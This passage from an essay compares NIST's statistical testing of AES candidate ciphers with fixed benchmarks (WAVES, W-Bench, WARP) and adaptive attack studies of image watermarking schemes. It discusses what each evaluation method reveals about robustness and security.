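LOKI97 had a different problem. *Security of Loki97*, a summary of work by Lars Knudsen and Vincent Rijmen, attributes the attacks to the cipher's round function, whose output was unbalanced and too often changed only slightly when the input changed slightly. An attacker who knows which bits to compare can detect such effects with enough data, about 2^56 blocks for LOKI97. That is about 300 million times the 226 million blocks NIST generated for all 15 ciphers together, so a bias that small had little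 chance of showing up in the tests.

FROG's weak keys were too rare for NIST to find by sampling. *Cryptanalysis of FROG* (Wagner, Ferguson and Schneier, 1999) describes several attacks, and the one that works on the most keys works on about one in 660 million. NIST used 24,576 random keys when it tested the effect of changing key bits, so the chance that any of them was vulnerable to this attack was about 1 in 27,000. The attack also targets FROG's decryption function, which is much weaker than its encryption function, and NIST tested only encryption.

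Other problems involved key lengths that NIST had not yet tested. The attack on DEAL concerned 192-bit keys, and CRYPTON's weak keys were 256 bits long. Kelsey, Schneier and Wagner found in *Key Schedule Weaknesses in SAFER+* that the influence of a 256-bit key spreads too slowly through the cipher, which allows an attack with the work of about 2^240 encryptions. NIST could have added longer keys to its suite, but more test data would not have exposed an attack that takes this much work.

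### Weakened versions of the finalists

NIST tested the five finalists again in the second round. Soto and Bassham (2000), in *Randomness Testing of the Advanced Encryption Standard Finalist Candidates*, used 192-bit and 256-bit keys, 189 tests and 80 new data sets. All five finalists appeared random. The only flag was for Serpent, where one test rejected 12 of 300 sequences. NIST repeated that experiment 3,892 times and never saw the result again.

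The same report contains a better comparison between the two methods. NIST also tested each finalist's output after every round or pair of rounds, using 128-bit keys and inputs that were mostly zeros. This shows how many rounds a cipher needs before its output passes all the tests. Nechvatal and colleagues had already published how many rounds attacks could reach, although they caution that many of these figures are partly estimates.

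| Finalist | Rounds in the full cipher | Output looks random from round | Rounds within reach of attack (1999) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rijndael | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Serpent | 32 | 4 | 15 |
| RC6 | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Twofish | 16 | 2 | 6 |
| MARS | 32 | 1 to 6, depending on the part tested | 12 |

Rijndael, the best-documented case, produced output that looked random from the third round on, but its designers already knew of an attack on six rounds that was faster than trying every 128-bit key. Lucks extended the attack to seven rounds for longer keys in *Attacking Seven Rounds of Rijndael under 192-bit and 256-bit Keys*. Versions of Rijndael with four, five or six rounds would therefore pass all 189 tests and still be broken in the academic sense.

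These results also show why such tests cannot measure a security margin. Rijndael's ten rounds are seven more than it needs to pass the tests, but only four more than the attacks reached. The attacks reached six rounds of both Rijndael and Twofish, even though Twofish's output looked random one round sooner.

Researchers still use statistical tests to study weakened ciphers. *Analyzing security margins of 100 cryptographic functions* describes a system that measures how well 109 functions mix their input by running 414 tests on versions with fewer rounds. A function that fails with nearly all its rounds in place would deserve further study.

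### What happened to the test suite

NIST published the tests for general use in 2000 as SP 800-22, a document on testing random number generators, including those that produce keys. In the current edition, Rukhin, Soto and colleagues (2010) describe the tests as a possible first step and warn that "statistical testing cannot serve as a substitute for cryptanalysis". Soto and Nechvatal, two of the co-authors, had worked on the AES evaluation.

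Many users ignored the warning. In 2022, Saarinen complained in *SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests* that companies and academics were still presenting results from such suites as their only evidence that a generator was secure. Saarinen considered SP 800-22 harmful and asked NIST to withdraw it. NIST's own validation programme had already stopped using it and required generators to meet stricter standards.

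Saarinen's best evidence comes from an appendix to SP 800-22 itself, which describes several example generators. They pass the tests even though none of them is suitable for modern cryptography. One outputs its entire internal state, so anyone who sees a block of output can calculate the next one. Another repeats the value of one byte every 1,024 bytes. Saarinen thinks a statistical test ought to detect that, but the suite does not. Standard ciphers and hash functions also pass when they run without any secret input, so anyone could reproduce their output.

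NIST decided in April 2022 to revise the document instead of withdrawing it. The new version is supposed to reject using the suite to assess cryptographic random number generators, although the current title describes the tests as being for generators in "cryptographic applications". NIST also plans to correct inconsistencies, take account of newer research and improve the software. It had not started a draft when it announced the decision, and in 2026 its website still listed the 2010 edition, with a note about the planned revision but no draft.

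### How far the comparison goes

Fifteen ciphers are too few to measure how well the tests predict security. Two of the five ciphers with major attacks had clean results, compared with seven of the other ten. This difference could easily be due to chance, because if the results were shuffled at random among the ciphers, those five would get two or fewer clean results about 29% of the time. The attack record is also uneven, because some candidates received much less analysis than others.

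Randomness of output was one part of NIST's security criterion, alongside resistance to cryptanalysis and the soundness of the underlying mathematics. NIST never meant the test suite to decide which ciphers were secure. It kept RC6 and Twofish even though the tests flagged them, and dropped LOKI97 and MAGENTA even though the tests did not. The tests' failure to flag weak ciphers would have caused harm only if NIST had relied on the tests alone.

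The candidates were also an unusual group, because designers can run statistical tests before they submit a cipher, as MAGENTA's did, and fix or abandon any design that fails. The tests might therefore have caught many bad designs that never reached NIST. But a clean result is less informative when designers have already tested for it, much as a watermark's score means less when its developers trained it on the operations in the test.

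Unlike NIST's suite, watermark suites test what users want to know, which is whether a mark survives, and they can include real attacks. NIST's suite contained no attacks, so its failure to detect broken ciphers does not show that a watermark suite must fail too.

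## What benchmark studies of watermarks measure and find

People have asked for common watermark tests almost since the modern technique appeared. In the late 1990s, Fabien Petitcolas and colleagues catalogued attacks on copyright-marking systems and argued for a standard way to evaluate them. StirMark, a test program from those years, applied a standard set of distortions to marked images. In 1999, Martin Kutter and Petitcolas proposed that, for fair comparison, testers report both visible damage to the image and errors in the recovered message. *WARP* counts 20 attacks in this early framework. Developers had to supply their own watermarks.

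Designers mostly continued to choose their own tests. *WAVES* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2024) lists the tests used for three well-known schemes: five distortions for StegaStamp, six for Tree-Ring, and twelve attacks for Stable Signature. The designers also measured success differently, so nobody could tell from the published figures which scheme was the most robust.

### WAVES: three schemes and 26 attacks

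An, Ding and colleagues ran the same tests on StegaStamp, Tree-Ring and Stable Signature. StegaStamp adds its watermark after the image is generated, Tree-Ring puts it in the starting noise, and Stable Signature retrains part of the generator to add it.

The team used 5,000 images from each of three collections and 26 attacks, most of them at several strengths. Twelve attacks are distortions such as rotation, blur and JPEG compression. Six are regeneration attacks, in which a generative model redraws the picture so that it looks much the same. The other eight are adversarial attacks, which make small calculated changes meant to mislead the detector. The team combined eight measures of image quality into one score for how much each attack damages the image. The table gives true positive rates at a false positive rate of 0.1%, averaged over strengths and collections.

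| Attack | Tree-Ring | Stable Signature | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 93% | 79% | 100% |
| Rotation | 38% | 59% | 36% |
| Blur | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| One regeneration by a diffusion model | 61% | 0% | 94% |
| Four regenerations in a row | 44% | 0% | 91% |
| Adversarial, by an attacker who has one component of the generator | 45% | 100% | 100% |
| Average of all 26 attacks | 73% | 67% | 89% |
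| Lowest of all 26 attacks | 28% | 0% | 36% |

Blur erased Stable Signature's mark but ruined many of the pictures, with an average damage score of 1.20. Regeneration erased the mark just as completely, with a score of only 0.30. Stable Signature adds its mark in the last stage of generation, and regeneration replaces that stage's output with another model's.

These results support the use of fixed suites. *WAVES* showed that Tree-Ring does not withstand regeneration, contrary to the conclusion of an earlier study. *WAVES* also found that Tree-Ring's detector depends on a component that many generators share and anyone can download, which gives attackers a way to disrupt it.

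All eight adversarial attacks left StegaStamp at 100% and Stable Signature at 99.7% or more. These scores are harder to interpret because the attackers in *WAVES* have "very limited knowledge" and never know which watermarking algorithm they face. They worked with substitute models, which the team suspects relied on different image features from the real detectors. The team acknowledges that an attacker who knew the algorithm might do better, and a contest that grew out of *WAVES* later tested this.

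### W-Bench: everyday AI editing

Regeneration was the only kind of AI editing in *WAVES*. *Robust Watermarking Using Generative Priors Against Image Editing* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduced the W-Bench suite to cover more kinds. It tests eleven schemes, all of which can mark existing photographs, against seven editing models and algorithms of four kinds: regeneration, changes to a whole picture from a written instruction, changes to a selected area, and turning a still picture into a video. The main score is the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%, averaged over the four kinds. W-Bench also compares the marked picture with the original using four standard measures.

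Most of the schemes failed to keep a detectable mark after the edits. StegaStamp and MBRS, a 2021 scheme, sometimes kept theirs but altered the pictures more visibly. Most of these edits test robustness rather than security, because someone who asks an editing program for blue velvet instead of red has no interest in the watermark. The failures therefore show that a scheme can fail badly even when nobody is attacking it.

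### WARP: 32 schemes and 34 attacks

*WARP*, published in November 2026, is much larger. It covers 26 post-hoc and six in-generation schemes, 34 attacks, and 1,000 images from each of two collections, and it uses 14 measures of quality and detection. The attacks include distortions, regeneration, "purification" methods, which researchers built to remove adversarial changes from images, and erasure methods that researchers had proposed or tested specifically against watermarks.

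The suite sets the false positive rate at 0.01% with the coin-toss formula described earlier. The team checked the formula on only one scheme, TrustMark, using 100,000 unmarked images. The decoded bits were not perfectly random, but the resulting detection rates differed only slightly from the calculated ones.

No scheme survived every attack tested. Newer schemes withstood moderate compression, blur and small crops well, but a 30-degree rotation defeated many of them. Regenerating the image with a recent, powerful image generator did the most harm and left almost no post-hoc marks detectable. Two in-generation schemes, Gaussian Shading and MaXsive, held up much better.

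*WARP* concludes that in-generation marks are safer against regeneration, which supports Cao and colleagues in their disagreement with Google's post-hoc approach. But in *WAVES*, post-hoc StegaStamp survived regeneration far better than Stable Signature, an in-generation scheme. How a scheme stores its mark seems to matter more than whether it adds the mark during or after generation.

Detection rates also depended heavily on the allowed false positive rate. Averaged over all attacks, HiDDeN's detection rate was 82% when the detector could wrongly flag one unmarked image in ten, but 1% when it could flag only one in 100 million. In a further test on five image collections, the average detection rate across 24 schemes rose from 59% on the smallest images to 73% on the largest.

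A separate experiment used each of the 26 post-hoc schemes as an attack, adding a second mark on top of the first. The first mark usually survived when the second came from a different scheme, but a second mark from the same scheme effectively erased it in most cases. The exceptions were mainly schemes with a key, where the first mark could survive if the second used a different key. The weakness is therefore largely due to the lack of keys, which Gesny and Giboulot criticise.

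### A benchmark for provenance services

*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) ranks schemes from the viewpoint of a company choosing a watermark to use. The company needs to look up where a file came from after a website has stripped out the attached record. It also needs a licence that allows commercial use, so only openly licensed schemes were eligible for the rankings.

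The study tested 25 image, 7 audio and 7 video configurations, many of which were the same scheme at different strengths. The samples were small, with 85 images, 46 audio clips and 6 video clips. All 32 tests applied routine operations such as compression, resizing, cropping and added noise. Quality measures included FLIP, which estimates the differences a viewer notices when switching between two versions of an image, and comparable measures for speech and video.

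Eighteen of the 25 image configurations qualified for ranking. PixelSeal came first for both images and video, and AudioSeal for audio.

The most useful finding was that TrustMark's own detector sometimes reported marks in unmarked images. Each image was tested in four versions, the original and three ordinary edits. For 5.9% to 15.3% of the images, depending on the TrustMark variant, the detector reported a mark in at least one version. TrustMark corrects errors in the message it reads, and random bits are sometimes close enough to a valid message to be corrected into one. When Kazempourradi and colleagues instead required 74 of 100 bits to match one expected message, they saw no false matches. A benchmark suite that only measured how well marks survive would have missed this problem.

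AudioSeal produced no false positives on the 46 unmarked clips, but with so few samples, its actual false positive rate could be as high as 7.7%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, testers would need 3,688 clips with no false positives.

### What is fixed about a fixed suite

*WAVES* and *WARP* both include attacks designed solely to remove watermarks, so it would be unfair to criticise these suites for using only mild tests. The fair objection is that the testers choose these attacks in advance.

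Two of the attacks that *WARP* runs on all 32 schemes target specific watermarks. Researchers developed one against StegaStamp, and TrustMark's designers built the other, a removal network, for their own mark. StegaStamp and TrustMark therefore each face an attack made for them, while many other schemes do not, perhaps only because nobody has published one yet. NIST had the same difficulty when assessing AES candidates that had no reported attacks.

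A fixed test suite can partly tailor its attacks to each scheme by specifying a rule for generating them. For example, the rule "mark the image again with the same scheme" produces a different attack on every scheme. In *WARP*, it exposed a weakness that tests with ordinary distortions had not shown. Such rules only work for weaknesses that testers already know to look for, and marking the image again requires the attacker to have a copy of the encoder.

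Benchmarks usually fix the strength of each attack as well. When *WARP* varied the strength of six attacks, one of them made nearly all the schemes' watermarks unreadable within a narrow range of visible damage. The only clear exception was DCT CAISS, a hand-designed scheme from 2011. At a single fixed strength, two schemes can therefore both pass even if one is much closer to failing, and the score does not show the difference. A cipher's security margin does measure how close it is to failing.

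The four suites also mainly test removal, so a high score in any of them is not evidence that a scheme resists forgery. *WAVES* did include a failed attempt to forge Tree-Ring's mark on clean images.

Benchmark developers acknowledge such limits. *WARP* leaves out fully adaptive attacks, which it warns could lead to different results, and does not assess formal security guarantees. Kazempourradi and colleagues write that their watermark tests measure "survival of ordinary distribution rather than security against a motivated adversary". They ran attacks that used full knowledge of the method only on fingerprints, the codes that a service computes from a file and looks up in a register, and not on watermarks.

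### How an average can hide a failure

Suppose that scheme A passes 25 tests with a detection rate of 98% and one test with 5%. Its average is

(25 × 98 + 5) / 26 ≈ 94.4%

Scheme B has a rate of 94.4% in each of the 26 tests, so it has the same average as scheme A. But an attacker who uses the attack from A's one bad test can remove A's mark from 95 images in 100, and B's from only about six. The attacker can easily find that attack if the benchmark publishes its results. Adding ten more tests that A passes at 98% would raise its average to 95.4% without making it harder to attack.

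An average makes more sense for ordinary use, where nobody is looking for the edit that damages the watermark most. Even then, it should weight common edits more heavily than rare ones, whereas a plain average weights every test equally.

*WAVES* shows the same effect in measured results. Tree-Ring and Stable Signature have similar average detection rates, 73% and 67%. But Stable Signature's rate was above 93% under 14 attacks and at most 0.1% under five others, while Tree-Ring's never fell below 28%.

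None of the four suites uses the worst attack as its main score:

| Suite | Main score | What else it reports |
|---|---|---|
| *WAVES* | Average detection rate within each of seven groups of attacks | A rate for each attack, averaged over strengths |
| W-Bench | Average detection rate over four kinds of editing | A rate for each kind |
| *WARP* | Average detection rate over all attacks | A rate for each scheme under each attack |
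| Kazempourradi and colleagues | A combined score for image quality, survival of one compression test, speed and cost | Accuracy for each configuration after each operation |

Readers can find most of the failures by looking past the main score, so the suites do not hide them. But even the detailed results include some averages. In *WAVES*, an attacker with a component of Tree-Ring's generator reduced the detection rate to 45% on average, but could reduce it to nearly zero at high attack strength.

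Rankings of attacks can mislead in a similar way. *WAVES* ranks a single regeneration as the strongest attack on StegaStamp and rotation as the fifth strongest, although 94% of the marks survive regeneration and only 36% survive rotation. This is because it first compares how much image quality an attacker must give up to reduce detection to 95%. *WARP* points out that pixel-by-pixel measures treat a rotated picture as badly damaged, even though a viewer sees the same content.

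Kazempourradi and colleagues report a worst case across kinds of content, but not across operations. To qualify, an image configuration must keep at least 95% of its bits correct after one JPEG setting, both overall and on the most difficult group of images. Video Seal passed easily and had a combined score of 0.90, close to PixelSeal's winning 0.95. But after a crop that kept half of each side, it got only 50.3% of its bits right, which is no better than guessing. All the TrustMark variants also failed the crop test. Watermark Anything kept 96.4% of its bits correct after the crop, but its combined score was only 0.57, largely because it is slower and costs more to run.

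Which scheme ranks first can also depend on which edits a test suite includes most often. In *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models*, three older schemes did better than the new one after compression and changes of appearance. The new scheme did better than Tree-Ring after geometric changes (49% against 47%) and after edits by a generative model (70% against 60%). These rates allow a false positive rate of 20%, which is far too high for most uses.

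### Training on the test

Training on a suite's own distortions can raise a scheme's score. *WAVES* reports a small-scale example, in which training Stable Signature's decoder on blur and rotation made it more robust to both but slightly reduced image quality. *WAVES* suggests training on regeneration and adversarial attacks as well. This is sensible advice for developers, but it would make the benchmark less informative about schemes trained this way.

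To check whether a watermarking scheme generalises, researchers usually test it on distortions they left out of training. In *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking*, Bistroń and Piotrowski (2026) argue that dividing distortions into seen and unseen is too coarse, because people may say that a scheme trained on one width of blur generalises when it survives another. They propose labelling each test by whether its distortion was never used in training, used within the same range of settings, or used only at other settings.

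One of their experiments shows how much the label can matter. They trained a decoder on colour changes, mild blur and a tone effect, then compared its error rate with that of a decoder trained without distortions. Random guessing would give an error rate of 50%.

| Test | Relation to the training | Errors without training | Errors with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild blur | Within the trained range | 1.6% | 0.01% |
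| Wider blur | Same kind, other settings | 48.9% | 7.5% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | Never used | 40.5% | 7.5% |
| JPEG compression | Never used | 28.8% | 32.9% |
| Rotation by 30 degrees | Never used | 49.5% | 49.6% |

Extra training improved the decoder's performance on one kind of damage that was absent from that training, made no difference on a second such kind and slightly reduced performance on a third. The result for mild blur gave no indication of these differences. The experiment covers only one design, which writes each bit in its own square of the image, and only the decoder received the extra training.

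Bistroń and Piotrowski also found that the visible severity of an attack did not predict its effect. Halving the brightness and cropping away half the image changed the pixels by almost the same amount, but halving the brightness caused errors in 0.01% of bits, while cropping caused errors in 49%. Testers therefore cannot assume that a scheme that survives a harsh distortion will survive a gentler one of another kind.

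Published rankings contain less obvious cases of the same problem. Lu and colleagues used W-Bench to test their own watermark, VINE, which ranked ahead of the rival schemes. They had studied how several editing models change an image, found that the models mainly erase fine detail, and trained VINE on kinds of blur that do the same. They also trained one version, VINE-Robust, on edits by InstructPix2Pix, one of the models in the test. The other version, VINE-Base, was trained on the blurs but not on the models' edits, and the reasoning behind it may well apply to other editors. But some of the models they had studied to choose the blurs were also in the test, and the rival schemes had no such preparation. The two later suites cannot confirm the result, because *WARP* does not include VINE and Kazempourradi and colleagues excluded it over its licence.

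*WARP* includes a similar case. Robust-Wide, one of its two most robust post-hoc schemes, was also trained to withstand edits by InstructPix2Pix, which is one of *WARP*'s 34 attacks. A single attack cannot explain such a high ranking, but the ranking still deserves the kind of label that Bistroń and Piotrowski propose.

### What fixed suites do well

A fixed suite gives every scheme the same amount of attention, whereas in a cipher competition some schemes get more than others. *WARP* covers more than 1,000 combinations of scheme and attack, far too many for experts to study one by one. Its rankings stayed similar when the team repeated the tests on five collections of images, with a rank correlation above 0.88 in every case (1 would mean an identical order).

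Because the code is public, other people can repeat the tests, and doing so sometimes uncovers new problems. Kazempourradi and colleagues found one that an expert looking for clever attacks might never have checked for. The same video file could produce different watermark bits on two types of processor, because the machines converted colours slightly differently.

Ordinary processing also affects far more files than attackers do, and small differences between schemes can matter in practice. The base and streaming versions of AudioSeal both kept more than 99% of their watermark bits correct after MP3 compression. After conversion to the low sampling rate of telephone audio and back, the base version kept 99.9% correct, but the streaming version kept only 50.5%. Kazempourradi and colleagues therefore recommend the base version for recordings that may pass through a telephone line.

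## Studies that let the attacker adapt to the watermark

In an adaptive evaluation, someone looks for an attack on a watermarking scheme after its designers have finished it, as cryptanalysts do with a cipher. A fixed suite uses attacks chosen before the scheme was finished.

### What makes an evaluation adaptive

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the attacker gets a complete description of the method but not the key. If the scheme has no key, the attacker also gets the detector. The evaluators have to state what else the attacker has: a few marked images, a service that marks pictures on request, yes-or-no answers from the detector, or none of these. They should also record the attacker's effort, including the number of queries, the computing time and the attacks that failed.

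To compare the two kinds of test fairly, researchers need to use the same scheme, the same false positive rate and the same limit on visible damage. The two results are then:

- fixed: the lowest detection rate under any attack in the suite that stays within the damage limit
- adaptive: the lowest detection rate under any change at all that stays within the limit

An adaptive attacker can also use every attack in the suite, so the adaptive rate can never be higher than the fixed one. Testing with the suite alone doesn't reveal the difference between the two. Nobody can calculate the adaptive rate exactly for a neural detector, so researchers only know the lowest rate anyone has reached so far.

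### Fixed and adaptive tests of the same schemes

*Leveraging Optimization for Adaptive Attacks on Image Watermarks* (Lukas, Diaa and colleagues, 2023) was an early comparison of ordinary distortions with adaptive attacks. It covered five watermarking schemes for the image generator Stable Diffusion, including Tree-Ring and RivaGAN. The attacker knew each method but not its key or message, could not query the detector, and had an older, weaker version of the generator. Seven ordinary distortions, including compression, cropping and rotation, failed to remove the marks. The adaptive attacks cut the detection rate to between 0.8% and 6.3% at a false positive rate of 1%, with little visible change to the images. At the lowest rate, the detector flagged marked images no more often than unmarked ones.

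The attacker succeeded without learning the defender's key. Lukas and colleagues consider this a sign of a design flaw, because the key seems to have had little effect. A cipher whose key had so little effect would be eliminated in the first round of a competition.

*Robust Watermarks Leak* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests an attacker with less information, who has only a single marked image and no knowledge of the scheme. It compares the attack with ordinary distortions on the same 100 photographs, using the same detection thresholds. The table shows how often each removed the mark.

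| Scheme | JPEG compression | Added noise | Blur | Attack by Ba and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StegaStamp | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| PIMoG | 0% | 1% | 0% | 87% |
| CIN | 2% | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| RivaGAN | 15% | 1% | 0% | 100% |
| HiDDeN | 57% | 81% | 5% | 77% |
| DwtDctSvd | 87% | 45% | 0% | 95% |
| DwtDct | 93% | 96% | 85% | 96% |

StegaStamp was the best of the seven schemes under ordinary distortions and tied for the worst under attack. The threshold favoured the detector, since only 57% of StegaStamp's bits had to match. For five of the seven, including StegaStamp, the attack changed the pixels less than JPEG compression did. The ranking of the other schemes was less stable. On a second set of photographs, the attack removed CIN's mark from 45% of the images and HiDDeN's from 96%.

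The adversarial attacks in *WAVES* had left all of StegaStamp's watermarks detectable. The attacker didn't know which scheme was used in either study, so the different outcome came from a better attack, not from more knowledge.

Kassis and Hengartner (2024), in *UnMarker*, also assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the scheme and has no access to the detector. Their attack limits how different the picture may look to a viewer. They tested it on seven schemes, and even the most resistant watermark was detected only 43% of the time. The seven included StegaStamp and Tree-Ring, which earlier attacks under such strict conditions had failed to defeat. According to the University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes*, the method worked more than half the time on several AI models, including one that uses Google's SynthID.

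Neither attack is strictly adaptive, because neither targets a particular scheme. Benchmark developers can add both to a fixed suite, and watermark designers can prepare for them. *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (November 2026) presents a new scheme as robust against the attack by Kassis and Hengartner. Fixed suites therefore miss some failures because they are out of date, and updating them would reveal those failures.

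### When the attacker has the detector

Gesny and Giboulot come closest to the fair comparison described above. They tested Video Seal, TrustMark and the hand-designed Broken-Arrows on 200 photographs, with the false positive rate set to one in a million for all three. They also made the marks equally strong, as measured by PSNR, which expresses the size of pixel changes in decibels (dB). A higher PSNR means a smaller change, and each additional 20 dB makes the change ten times smaller. Each watermark had a PSNR of 42 dB, or a typical change of about two brightness levels out of 255.

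All three schemes held up well under ordinary processing. Removing a mark required damage of 30 dB or worse, about four times the change the watermark had made. Video Seal did best, slightly ahead of Broken-Arrows, and TrustMark came last.

The order changed once the attacker could inspect the detector. The attacker could then remove the neural marks at around 60 dB, with a change roughly one-eighth the size of the watermark's, equivalent to shifting one pixel value in 15 by a single level. Removing every Broken-Arrows mark took a change slightly larger than the watermark's own, at about 40 dB, even though the attacker also had the key. An attacker who knew only the method would presumably have had to damage the image more.

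The gap was also large when the attacker saw only the detector's yes-or-no answers. With 2,000 queries per image, the attacker had to change Broken-Arrows images five to six times as much as images with the other watermarks. When the attacker had to use a substitute for the detector, Broken-Arrows was the most secure if the attacked image had to stay at 35 dB or better, but Video Seal did better if more damage was allowed.

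A fixed suite of compression, noise and similar edits would therefore have ranked Video Seal narrowly first and missed its much greater weakness against attackers who have the detector. But the study left out cropping and rotation, which neural schemes handle fairly well and hand-designed ones often do not. It also tested only whether a mark was present, although Video Seal and TrustMark were built to carry long messages.

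### Why neural detectors are easy to fool

In an appendix to their later paper, Gesny and Giboulot estimated how sensitive four decoders are to small changes in an image. They used the Lipschitz constant, which limits how far a function's output can move when its input changes:

change needed in the image ≥ required shift in the decoder's output / L

If L is 1, the image must change by at least one unit to shift the output by one unit. If L is 1,000, a change a thousand times smaller might be enough. Broken-Arrows has an L of 1 by design. For the neural decoders, Gesny and Giboulot estimated average values of L in the neighborhoods of 100 ordinary images, because the true maximum for a large network is too hard to compute.

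The same paper reports how much of the message survives various kinds of processing. In the next table, 1 means the decoder recovers every bit and 0 means it does no better than guessing. The removal attack did not use the detector.

| Scheme | After JPEG at quality 50 | After a 90° rotation | After a removal attack | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelSeal | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 1,079 |
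| Video Seal | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 595 |
| TrustMark | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 120 |
| Broken-Arrows | not tested | not tested | not tested | 1 |

Among the neural schemes, PixelSeal is the most robust and also has the highest estimated sensitivity. It won the image and video rankings of Kazempourradi and colleagues. But the sensitivity estimate does not show that attacks succeeded. In the removal attack that Gesny and Giboulot ran, PixelSeal kept the most information, so the order was the same as in the ordinary tests.

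The values of L for different networks are also hard to compare. Doubling all of a decoder's outputs would double L, but it would also double the shift needed to change the decoder's decision, so the scheme would be no easier to attack. The figures support the claim that neural decoders as a group lack a protection that Broken-Arrows has, but they do not show that PixelSeal is nine times easier to defeat than TrustMark.

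### Does training for robustness weaken security?

Ba and colleagues argue that robustness itself causes insecurity. A picture has limited room for a hidden signal. To make the mark survive more damage, the encoder has to repeat or strengthen it, and once the inconspicuous places are full, the encoder has to use more noticeable ones. Outsiders can then find traces of the mark and use them to remove or forge it.

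Their mathematical proof covers only part of this argument, namely that image quality must fall when the demand for robustness exceeds the available room. Their claim that the resulting traces help an attacker rests on experiments, which compare seven schemes that differ in many ways besides robustness. Their attack also had limited success on Tree-Ring, whose mark is closely tied to the content of the picture.

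A better test would compare two versions of the same scheme. In *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained StegaStamp and HiDDeN with and without distortions. Their attacker could ask the service to mark pictures and had images carrying a victim's 100-bit message, but did not know the message. The attacker tried to forge the victim's mark on another picture and to read the message. The table gives the share of correct bits, where 50% is guessing. It also includes an extra training objective that Zhang and colleagues proposed to reduce leaks.

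| Scheme and images | Attacker's aim | Plain training | Robust training | Robust training with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StegaStamp, everyday photos | Forge | 67% | 99% | 95% |
| StegaStamp, faces | Forge | 85% | 100% | 95% |
| HiDDeN, everyday photos | Forge | 54% | 56% | 55% |
| HiDDeN, faces | Forge | 57% | 59% | 58% |
| StegaStamp, everyday photos | Read | 83% | 97% | 83% |
| StegaStamp, faces | Read | 76% | 98% | 78% |
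| HiDDeN, everyday photos | Read | 63% | 66% | 64% |
| HiDDeN, faces | Read | 67% | 69% | 65% |

The effect is large for StegaStamp. If a detector required 74 of 100 bits to match, as Kazempourradi and colleagues did for TrustMark, the average forgery on everyday photos would fail against the plain version and pass against the robust one. The difference is small for HiDDeN in these tests, which gave the forger 30 marked images. It was larger when the forger had only one (63% against 53% on everyday photos), but most of those forgeries would still have failed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training with noise made HiDDeN's decoder less accurate, including on forgeries.

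The remedy restored message reading on StegaStamp almost to the level of the plain version. It did little against forgery, because 95 correct bits out of 100 would pass any reasonable threshold.

Part of the effect could come from the strength of the mark. Some of the robust versions of StegaStamp changed the images much more than the plain version did, and a stronger mark is easier to copy. But this does not explain every case. When Zhang and colleagues trained StegaStamp to withstand small geometric changes to pictures of faces, the mark became fainter than in the plain version, but forgeries made from a single image had 92% of their bits correct, compared with 83% for the plain version.

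The later paper by Gesny and Giboulot gives evidence that more robust watermarks do not always leak more. In a simple forgery test, PixelSeal and Video Seal leaked almost nothing (0.003 and 0.002 on the scale used above), while the less robust TrustMark leaked 0.059. Their own scheme, SNW, adds a secret key to PixelSeal's network design. It leaked 0.113 at first, but a short round of further training cut this to zero without reducing how much information the mark carried in undamaged images.

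Robust training can make a scheme easier to forge, as it clearly did for StegaStamp. The effect depends on the design, and designers can sometimes reduce it once they test for it. But the robust version of StegaStamp would score higher on a benchmark that measures only whether watermarks survive, and the results wouldn't show that it is easier to forge.

### Effort, comparability and access

One weakness of adaptive evaluations is that their results depend on how hard the attacker tried. For example, Lukas and colleagues used two attacks against the schemes RivaGAN and WDM. One attack could not remove either scheme's marks within the damage they allowed, but the other removed both. If they had tried only the first attack, both schemes would have looked secure.

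This objection applies less to a successful attack, because more effort can only make the result worse for the scheme. Hand-designed schemes can also have an advantage. Gesny and Giboulot used a formula to calculate the best possible attack on Broken-Arrows, so further work will not lower the figure of about 40 dB. No such formula exists for the neural schemes.

Results from different papers are also hard to compare. Lukas and colleagues allowed a false positive rate of 1%, Ba and colleagues aimed for 5%, and Gesny and Giboulot allowed one in a million. Reports of image damage differ too. Kassis and Hengartner say their attack preserves image quality better than earlier attacks, but *DeMark* (2026), which proposes a rival attack, reports that theirs causes noticeable quality loss and takes up to five minutes of computing per image.

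Results for Tree-Ring vary widely. Lukas and colleagues reduced its detection rate to 5%, whereas Ba and colleagues had little success against it. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) repeats Kassis and Hengartner's attack, using images from 100 prompts. The detection rate fell to 18% when the attack included a 10% crop, but one version without the crop left about 96% of the marks detectable. Much of the attack's success against Tree-Ring therefore came from cropping, an ordinary edit that fixed suites already include.

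The objection about access is more serious. Kassis and Hengartner criticise earlier studies for assuming access that real attackers often lack, such as to answers from the detector, unmarked images from the provider or a generator similar to the provider's. Lukas and colleagues make the last of these assumptions. They acknowledge that a company can prevent adaptive attacks by keeping its method secret, but add that anyone who later learns the method may be able to carry them out.

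The strongest attacker is therefore more realistic for some schemes than for others. Anyone can download the published versions of PixelSeal, Video Seal and TrustMark, so attackers have full access if a company uses those versions unchanged. If a company keeps both its design and its detector private, the results for attackers with less access are a better guide to the risk, at least until the method leaks.

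### What happened with defences against adversarial examples

Researchers who protect image classifiers had the same argument some years earlier. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten published methods of detecting adversarial examples, which are images subtly altered to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Lukas and colleagues credit them with the first study of adaptive attacks in that field.

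Designers then began to include adaptive attacks in their own evaluations, but these evaluations could still miss weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues re-examined 13 defences from leading conferences whose designers had tried to test against adaptive attacks, and defeated all of them. No single strategy would have worked on all 13, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because each defence needs its own analysis. Their study supports the main idea behind cipher competitions, that people other than the designers should do the attacking.

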